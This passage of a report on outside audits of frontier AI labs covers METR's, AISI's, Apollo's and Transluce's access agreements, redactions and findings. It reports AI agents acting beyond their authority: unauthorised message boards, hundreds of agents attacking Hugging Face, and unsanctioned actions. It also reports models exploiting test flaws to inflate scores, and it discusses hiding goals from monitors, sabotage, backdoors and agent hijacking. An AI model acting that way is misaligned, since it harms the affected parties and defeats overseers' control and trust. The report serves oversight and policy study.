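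#### A hardened network

AISI's latest test, published in December, measured models' ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than their restraint. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research section of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

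AISI obtained these results without the models' usual safeguards and without any human or AI team responding to the attack. It had also switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The test is good evidence that the newer models are much stronger attackers than GPT-5.6 Sol, but weaker evidence about how they would do against a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded most directly, advising organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

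### Whether outside investigations prevent failures

An investigation prevents harm most directly when it finds a weakness that the developer doesn't know about and no one has yet exploited. The clearest example is from 2025, when testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two flaws unknown to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the testers at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and in about half of their attempts they could take control of the computer systems available to the agent. The risk came from this combination, and finding it took people with experience of both ordinary software security and AI agents.

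The 2026 findings are less clear-cut:

| Finding | Timing | New to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring (METR) | Before any known harm | Yes, several vulnerabilities |
| Small rogue deployments were plausible (METR) | Before any known harm | Partly; the judgement was METR's, but much of the evidence came from the companies |
| How and why agents attacked Hugging Face (METR and Redwood Research) | After the harm | Partly; OpenAI knew about the attack, but the outsiders gave a different account of the motive |
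| Unsanctioned actions in July (AISI) | After the actions, with no resulting harm found | Yes, at least to OpenAI |
| Simulated supply-chain attacks by Astra (AISI) | Before public release | Probably, since OpenAI's own test had pointed the other way |

Early findings don't necessarily prevent incidents. METR warned in May that agents inside AI companies might soon be able to run more robust rogue deployments. Agents in training at OpenAI began using unauthorised message boards the same month, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI had launched those agents itself, so the attack does not fully fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but it did involve hundreds of agents cooperating for days in ways nobody had authorised. METR had identified the right kind of danger but not the shared package store that made this attack possible, and a company's engineers can fix little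 in response to a general warning.

AISI's findings on Astra were much more specific, and OpenAI received them in time to include in the system card. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test. That may have been reasonable, but AISI's findings don't measure how much those safeguards reduce the risk.

Explaining a failure after it has caused harm can still prevent a repeat. AISI based its simulation of supply-chain attacks directly on its July incident, and OpenAI's new test came from the Hugging Face attack. AISI warns, however, that tests based on past incidents can miss new kinds of failure. In October, AISI (2026) followed up with a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, and Anthropic separately analyzed the same incident. Having two independent explanations helps check each one, though neither can show that the next model will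 behave better.

Nobody has measured whether outside audits reduce the number of serious failures. That would require comparing similar developers with and without audits. The four companies in METR's pilot volunteered, so they may differ from those that would refuse. Their models also changed quickly during the year, so it is hard to compare a company before and after an audit.

Even with a comparison group, researchers would need many incidents to tell whether audits reduce them. Suppose four audited developers had two serious incidents in a year and four similar unaudited developers had four. If audits had no effect, and each of the six incidents was equally likely to happen in either group, the audited group would still have two or fewer about a third of the time (22/64 ≈ 0.34).

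Counting incidents also penalises companies that look for them. Anthropic found its January break-in only while gathering records for METR, so the outside investigation increased the number of known incidents without making anything less safe. METR has urged companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. If several companies used the same definitions, these logs would give researchers a baseline for judging whether failures become rarer after an audit.

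## Fitting outside audits into a developer's internal testing

An audit can save a developer some internal work, but staff also have to prepare documents, answer questions and investigate the auditor's findings. Problems during outside tests can create more work, and such problems led OpenAI to promise a review in August. Whether an audit saves work overall depends largely on which tests the developer keeps, which it asks outsiders to repeat and which it hands over.

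### Dividing the tests

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of outside assessments:

- **Confirmation:** outsiders check the developer's own tests and the conclusions it drew from them.
- **Robustness:** outsiders test the developer's claims with methods of their own.
- **Supplementation:** outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

Supplementation is the most likely to save work, because the developer doesn't need a permanent team for every specialised risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how a panel of experts tested their own biological scenarios on a model that answers harmful requests, then rated how much its answers would help a novice. OpenAI used the ratings when deciding whether to release ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

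Confirming a developer's test results usually adds work, because the developer has to give the outsider the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. Reviewing the design of a test takes less work, and the Forum recommends doing it early. If a reviewer notices that a test of weapons knowledge actually measures general microbiology, the developer can correct the test before using it on several models. But a design review can't catch mistakes that appear only when the test runs.

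OpenAI chose a design review for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could train the models further until they became dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Testing this takes equipment and skills that few organisations outside the largest developers have, so OpenAI ran the experiment internally and spent several weeks sharing methods and results with outside reviewers. It changed the final procedure in response to their advice, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This avoided a second expensive experiment, but the reviewers had to trust that OpenAI had run the first one properly.

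The table below is one way to divide the work. It builds on the Forum's three functions and on OpenAI's practice.

| Kind of test | Decision | The outsider's task | Effect on the developer's workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tests that run on every checkpoint | Keep in-house | Review the method once, then repeat a random sample | Small increase |
| Tests that need very large computing resources | Keep in-house | Review the method and raw results | Some extra documentation, but no second run |
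| Results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold | Repeat outside | Rerun the developer's test | Increase |
| Attacks on safeguards and tests for scheming | Do both separately | Use independent methods | Increase, especially if the outsider finds something new |
| Tests that need rare or classified knowledge | Hand over | Design and run the test | Decrease |
| The overall argument that a model is safe | Keep in-house | Check the reasoning and the evidence | Increase, mainly from revisions |

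A model far below any danger threshold may need only a few of these checks. Even when a developer hands a test over to an outside auditor, it should keep someone on staff who understands the subject. Otherwise nobody at the company could judge a worrying result or fix the problem behind it.

### From a shared specification to a retest

Before anyone repeats a test, the developer and the auditor need a written specification. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends recording the claim being tested, the exact system, the budget and the checks for misleading results. The system description should include the harness, meaning the tools, memory and other software that let a model carry out a task.

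These details can change the result substantially. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Scoring rules also matter. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after METR excluded successes that the model achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without a rule for such cases, a developer and an auditor could run the same test and publish very different numbers.

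A developer could also use the specification to keep an auditor away from awkward questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and measures, and to widen the audit's scope if they find something unexpected. A sensible arrangement is for the developer to share the specifications of tests the auditor will repeat, and for the auditor to keep its own tests private.

The auditor then chooses which internal results to reproduce. Suppose the developer reports 60 results, of which six are wrong, and the auditor repeats 12 at random. The sample has about a 75% chance of including at least one wrong result. If only one result is wrong, the chance falls to 20%. Random sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread errors but poor at finding a single critical one, so the auditor should also repeat every result on which the release decision depends.

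The specification should state how large a difference counts as a failure to reproduce. If a model succeeds in 30 of the developer's 100 runs and 22 of the auditor's 100, the gap is 8 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.22 × 0.78/100), or about 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs each, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the same gap would suggest that the two tests differed.

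When the auditor finds a problem, the report to the developer should give the model version, the steps to reproduce the problem, how often it occurs and how much damage it could do. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors and to have their objections recorded, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

Some fixes are quick. After the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported the flaws that let it take control of ChatGPT Agent's computer systems, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A tester can check such a fix by repeating the attack and then trying variations of it.

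Changes to a model's behaviour are harder to check because the developer may have trained the model on the examples in the auditor's report, so a retest needs new examples. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test material without permission.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

The best-documented example of this process is a pilot from 2025. Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model hiding backdoors in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. Anthropic relied on three general claims:

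1. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received an unredacted draft of the risk report on 20 August, and soon afterwards the draft of a parallel review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic also supplied sample data from its alignment assessments and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could also talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

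METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the safety argument depended on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its measured abilities. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. If it had, the model might have learned to leave such thoughts out, and their absence would be weaker evidence of good intentions.

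Anthropic at first answered that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the strongest evidence that the review was worth doing, because Anthropic's staff had all the records but found the problem only after an outsider questioned their first answer.

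METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers in its internal chat and let METR contact staff privately. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no major inconsistencies but couldn't confirm much about the whole company.

During the review, METR also avoided some unnecessary work by talking to Anthropic's researchers. It had considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own collection of misbehaviour by AI agents, but dropped the idea because the monitors were designed to detect different behaviour.

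An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three and nine. These numbers don't translate directly into fixes, since some of the final issues were new. METR had three significant objections to the final report:

- The model might not need to write down its reasoning about misaligned goals, so the monitors might see few signs of them. Anthropic thought this very unlikely because of the model's limited abilities. METR replied that hiding a goal might be simple or instinctive, even for a model that struggles with complicated plans.
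- The model might recognise tests without mentioning it, which would make Anthropic's alignment assessment less reliable than Anthropic claimed.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. That reasoning will become less useful as models improve.

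The process took almost ten weeks and ended on 28 October. Both models were already in use, so the review could not have influenced their release.

Anthropic and METR have since repeated the exercise. METR reviewed two successive versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in early 2026. In May, METR (2026) published original and updated reviews of the section on automated research in another Anthropic report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. This time they disagreed about the main point. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

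### When auditors help to design the tests

METR suggested changes to Anthropic's report and then assessed the revised version. This is a mild form of a problem that worries auditors in every industry. Someone who helps design a test or safeguard and later audits it is judging their own work, and may overlook its flaws or hesitate to admit them.

The usual remedy is to separate the two roles. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep audits strictly separate from other services such as consulting, as firms already do in American financial auditing and European aviation certification. Under this rule, the outside experts who helped OpenAI improve its gpt-oss experiment should not later certify that experiment, and Goodfire should not audit the methods it helps OpenAI develop.

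Government institutes have a similar conflict. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that the institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies strengthen their systems. An institute that has spent months improving a safeguard may find it harder to tell ministers that the safeguard is poor.

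Strict separation would shrink an already small pool of auditors. The person who built a biology test, for example, may be one of very few people qualified to judge it. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which people who recently worked at a developer could do a narrow technical task as subcontractors but could not lead the audit. The same compromise would suit people who have designed a developer's tests, as long as the audit report disclosed the arrangement.

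Auditors can still give useful feedback. They can reasonably explain what is wrong and what evidence would change their minds, but they should leave the developer, or another firm, to design the solution.

### Reviewing changes instead of whole releases

Developers change their systems too often for an auditor to repeat every check after each change. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting the frequency of each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would review governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year, in addition to reviews after major events and automated checks for configuration drift.

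The Anthropic pilot included a simple version of this idea. Anthropic specified which later models its assessment would cover. METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was among them, based partly on confidential details of how it differed from Opus 4, so Opus 4.1 did not need a full assessment of its own.

The difficult part is deciding which changes are big enough to matter. Financial auditors have established ways of judging whether an error is material, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. Until they do, the audit contract could list the triggers:

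- a new model, or further training of an existing one;
- new tools or wider permissions for an agent;
- the removal or weakening of a safeguard;
- a serious incident;
- a test result close to a danger threshold.

Brundage and colleagues expect developers to warn auditors about upcoming changes. Auditors should also be able to read the change log directly, because otherwise developers alone decide which changes to mention.

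Continuous monitoring can waste a lot of time if the alarms are too sensitive. If an auditor checks 50 measures of a model's behaviour every day and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be an average of 2.5 false alarms a day. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would reduce them to about one every 20 days, but the auditor would also miss more small changes.

The calendar below is illustrative. It assumes a major release with about four months of preparation.

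| Time | Developer's work | Auditor's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 13 weeks before release | Plans tests and trains early checkpoints | Reviews test designs, agrees specifications, prepares private tests |
| 12 to 9 weeks before | Decides whether staff may use the model internally | Examines controls on internal use, requests documents, starts specialist tests |
| 8 to 5 weeks before | Runs the main tests of abilities and safeguards | Repeats selected results, runs its own tests, interviews staff |
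| 4 to 3 weeks before | Prepares the launch candidate | Repeats the most important tests on it and reports its findings |
| 2 weeks before to release | Fixes problems and decides whether to release | Retests the fixes with new examples and lists unresolved issues |
| Release day | Releases the model | Checks that the released version matches the tested one |
| After release | Logs changes and incidents | Monitors the system and reviews any triggering event |

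The developer and the auditor should agree at the start which findings would delay the release, since that decision becomes much harder two weeks before launch. A developer that releases a model every month could not follow this calendar each time, but it could go through the full sequence once or twice a year and have the auditor examine only what has changed in the releases in between.

### One audit for many customers and regulators

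A large developer may have to answer similar safety questions from hundreds of business customers and several governments. Software companies handle this problem with SOC 2 reports. An accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data, and the company gives the same report to every customer who asks, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A Type 1 report describes the company's controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of typically several months. Type 2 would suit AI better because AI systems change so often.

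An AI auditor could likewise collect evidence once and use it for several conclusions. The same staff interviews and incident logs might show whether a developer follows its own safety framework, as the Illinois law requires, and whether it meets a customer's security standards. The auditor would need to write each conclusion separately, because the criteria differ.

Customers would still have to do some testing, because an audit of a general-purpose model can't establish whether the model is safe in, for example, a bank's payment system, with the bank's own data and permissions. Sharing one audit also spreads its mistakes, much as sharing one testing firm did in the Irregular incidents.

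### Reports from researchers without a contract

People outside any audit also find flaws, often just by using a model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to help them report what they find. Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith research. A shared channel would pass each report to every company affected, because an attack on one model often works on others.

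Safe harbours matter because developers' terms of use often forbid people from seeking harmful outputs. A researcher who does so to expose a weakness could lose their account or face legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

The wider industry was not much better prepared. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with AI products, up to August 2025. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among developers of general-purpose models, only 8% lacked a channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

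These policies mostly covered familiar security problems, such as one customer gaining access to another's data. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, but only three of those accepted reports of them. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. This reasoning is much weaker when a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen than when it gets one to swear.

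Developers and their suppliers have since filled some of the gaps. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it promise to waive some terms of service for researchers, not to sue them, and to support them if someone else takes legal action. HackerOne's announcement did not name any organisation that had adopted the safe harbour.

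In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time. This rule saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, though it excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once when tried on 20 people (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), assuming the attempts are independent.

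OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks. The company runs separate programmes for some of them, including one on biological risks that is open only to selected applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper complains that such agreements can keep vulnerabilities from the public, and that each developer has its own reporting process. HackerOne's safe harbour and OpenAI's bounties also cover one company's systems at a time, so a researcher whose attack works on five companies' models may have to report it five times.

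A developer can make these reports part of its internal testing by turning each confirmed flaw into a test for future models. An auditor could then sample old reports and check how quickly the developer responded, whether the fixes still work and whether the developer rejected any serious findings.

### Whether audits save time or money

No published study appears to measure how much time or money outside audits save AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum writes that repeating tests has real costs but gives no figures. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software. Studies cited by Piao and colleagues found that bug bounties often uncover flaws more cheaply than internal security spending. That finding may not apply to audits, because companies pay bounties for individual flaws, while auditors also have to spend time on areas where nothing is wrong.

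Developers could measure the effect fairly easily by recording the staff hours they spend on an audit, the internal tests they drop because of it, and the customer questions they use it to answer.

Whether an audit saves a developer time could depend largely on how many large customers it has. Suppose an audit takes 600 hours of the developer's staff time and cuts the work of answering each large customer's safety questions from 20 hours to five. The developer would break even at 40 such customers, before counting the auditor's fee. With ten, it would lose 450 hours and need another reason to want an audit.

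## Agreeing on access to staff, redactions and publication

Anthropic and OpenAI opened their offices to outside evaluators because their chief executives had promised to, not to save time. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that urged the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access and that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

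Employees can read internal messages and question their colleagues, but they usually can't publish what they learn. An auditor needs to publish, so a developer takes a bigger risk by giving one access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In its own proposals to developers on 14 October, METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

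### What an agreement has to settle

An auditor and a developer need to agree on at least eight terms before the work starts:

- Scope: which claims, models and periods the auditor may examine, and who can widen the list.
- Systems: which models, code, records and internal tools the auditor may use.
- Staff interviews: whom the auditor may question, and whether the company learns who said what.
- Time: how long the auditor has, and whether the clock stops while a request for access is pending.
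- Correction of errors: how long the developer has to read a draft, and who decides whether a correction is right.
- Grounds for redaction: what kinds of information the developer may remove.
- Right to publish: whether the developer can block or delay a report.
- Protection of employees: what prevents the company from punishing someone for talking to the auditor.

One weak term in an audit agreement can undermine another. A right to publish is of little use if the developer can redact all the evidence, and auditors who are allowed to interview staff will learn little if the staff are afraid to answer.

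### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

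METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material. A veto would let a developer suppress a damaging report without anyone outside knowing the report existed. When text is only redacted, readers can see that something is missing, and METR can tell them how much it matters.

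So far only METR has these terms, which belong to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access than METR but have similar publication rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

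According to Infobae's summary, Anthropic said that an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's current arrangement does not meet the last of Anthropic's own requirements. Anthropic disclosed this by describing the tiers openly, and it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

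Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomes the arrangement. He says it is exactly the oversight people have been asking for and that companies rarely volunteer for it.

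Krell's arithmetic is hard to dispute. Anthropic's own search for agent incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, so METR will have to choose what to examine, and readers will need to know what it left out. The comparison with banks also fails on independence, because Anthropic chose METR and banks can't choose their examiners.

### METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research

METR published a different investigation of Anthropic on 5 November, on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with researchers.

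METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure too.

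METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

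#### What Anthropic removed

Readers can check little of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* carries a German translation of METR's complaint that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should for a question this important. METR added a table of the main evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

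Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. METR had seen no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. Outside experts might have been able to help, but they could not see the evidence.

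This was much heavier redaction than in the spring, when METR reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and could read five passages that were missing from the public version.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR on the day of publication in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about.

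The roadmap argument is serious because a competitor that copied Anthropic's methods could make everyone less safe. But it is less convincing for evidence about how large the acceleration is than for evidence about how Anthropic achieved it, since a competitor can't learn what to do from a growth rate. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the redactions also limited METR's ability to communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had strong commercial reasons to control what investors and competitors learned.

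Anthropic did not prevent METR from criticising it. METR read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. An outsider could not have established this from the published text. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against that policy.

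#### A test for the October terms

McCandlish says this investigation is separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. Anthropic could remove anything not already public from the investigation's November report, but under the embedded terms it can redact only in narrow categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples.

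The causes of faster research don't obviously belong in any of those three categories. If Anthropic wants to redact similar evidence from a report by the embedded team, it will need another category or a very broad definition of architecture. METR would then be free to object publicly. METR's first report under the embedded terms should show whether the categories are as narrow as Anthropic suggests.

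### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, partly to support its commitments under a White House accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors, each with a different task. It includes protocols for setting the scope, working on site, resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

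Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. If all six work full time, that amounts to about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Apollo is looking for "subversion", which means attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
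2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, as well as training run results along with the models' available reasoning and rewards. Apollo will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

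Transluce has six weeks from early December, including the Christmas holidays, to examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. It and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI's plans with METR were less settled when it announced them. It intended to have METR look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR would set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within that run. OpenAI had also agreed in principle to another test of its monitors.

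Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. An auditor with that history would have to disclose it, even if the talks had ended.

### Comparing the terms

The table compares the three arrangements whose terms the parties have described in most detail. It leaves out Goodfire's work and METR's planned work at OpenAI.

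| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Systems | Tools roughly equal to those of the company's risk teams | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
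| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Information that is infeasible or risky to share, or that exposes intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access |
| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
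| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to publish | Yes, without approval | Yes, but with limits on what employees say | Yes, but no results on internal-only models |
| Right to explain limits | Can dispute redactions publicly | Can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Can list requests for access and refusals, and explain whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

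The largest difference is in the grounds for redaction. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so OpenAI could remove almost all of Transluce's evidence without breaking the agreement. Anthropic had an equally broad right in the November investigation and used it heavily. Narrow categories of redactable information give the developer less control, but they make it possible to dispute whether a particular redaction is allowed.

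The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious restriction. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher than the 1.7 times in one of the company's own system cards because METR had included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains that METR identified them by codenames such as "Model 2" and "Model 3". OpenAI could have let Transluce publish results under similar codenames. An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and these terms would prevent Transluce from publishing its test results for a model like that.

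If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so people with oversight of OpenAI can check whether a redaction hides something important, although the public still has to trust them to act if it does.

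Under these agreements, companies can point out factual errors and request redactions at about the same stage. OpenAI, for example, will receive Transluce's report before release and can then do both. Transluce has editorial control, so it can reject a "correction" that is really a disagreement about the conclusion. METR kept the same freedom when it gave four companies a week to read its Frontier Risk Report.

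### The argument over Apollo's access

Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly about the scope of their pilot within three weeks of announcing it. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of failing to give the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as covering only the reinforcement learning part of one model's training.

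Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

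Starting with the largest run is sensible, since any problem there could affect OpenAI's most capable models. But Apollo's claims cover much more than one run. If Apollo found a model attempting subversion in that run, it could reject the claim that models never do so. Finding nothing would not confirm the claim, because an attempt might have happened in another model, at another stage of training or during everyday use inside the company.

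Apollo Research had anticipated this problem in late September, when it argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Two days later, its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out nearly the same four claims and argued that developers must be able to make all of them confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, thinks OpenAI has given Apollo too little access for the task and predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

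Apollo Research would be free to publish that result. It calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. A public statement that restricted access had prevented a conclusion would embarrass OpenAI and give it a reason to provide more access next time, but would not establish whether the models are safe.

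More precise drafting might have prevented the argument. In the announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI offers Apollo "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage. If the agreement uses the same words, OpenAI and Apollo can easily disagree about what those words cover. The agreement could instead list the training runs, models and periods of internal use that Apollo needs for each claim, and set a deadline for OpenAI to answer further requests.

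#### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

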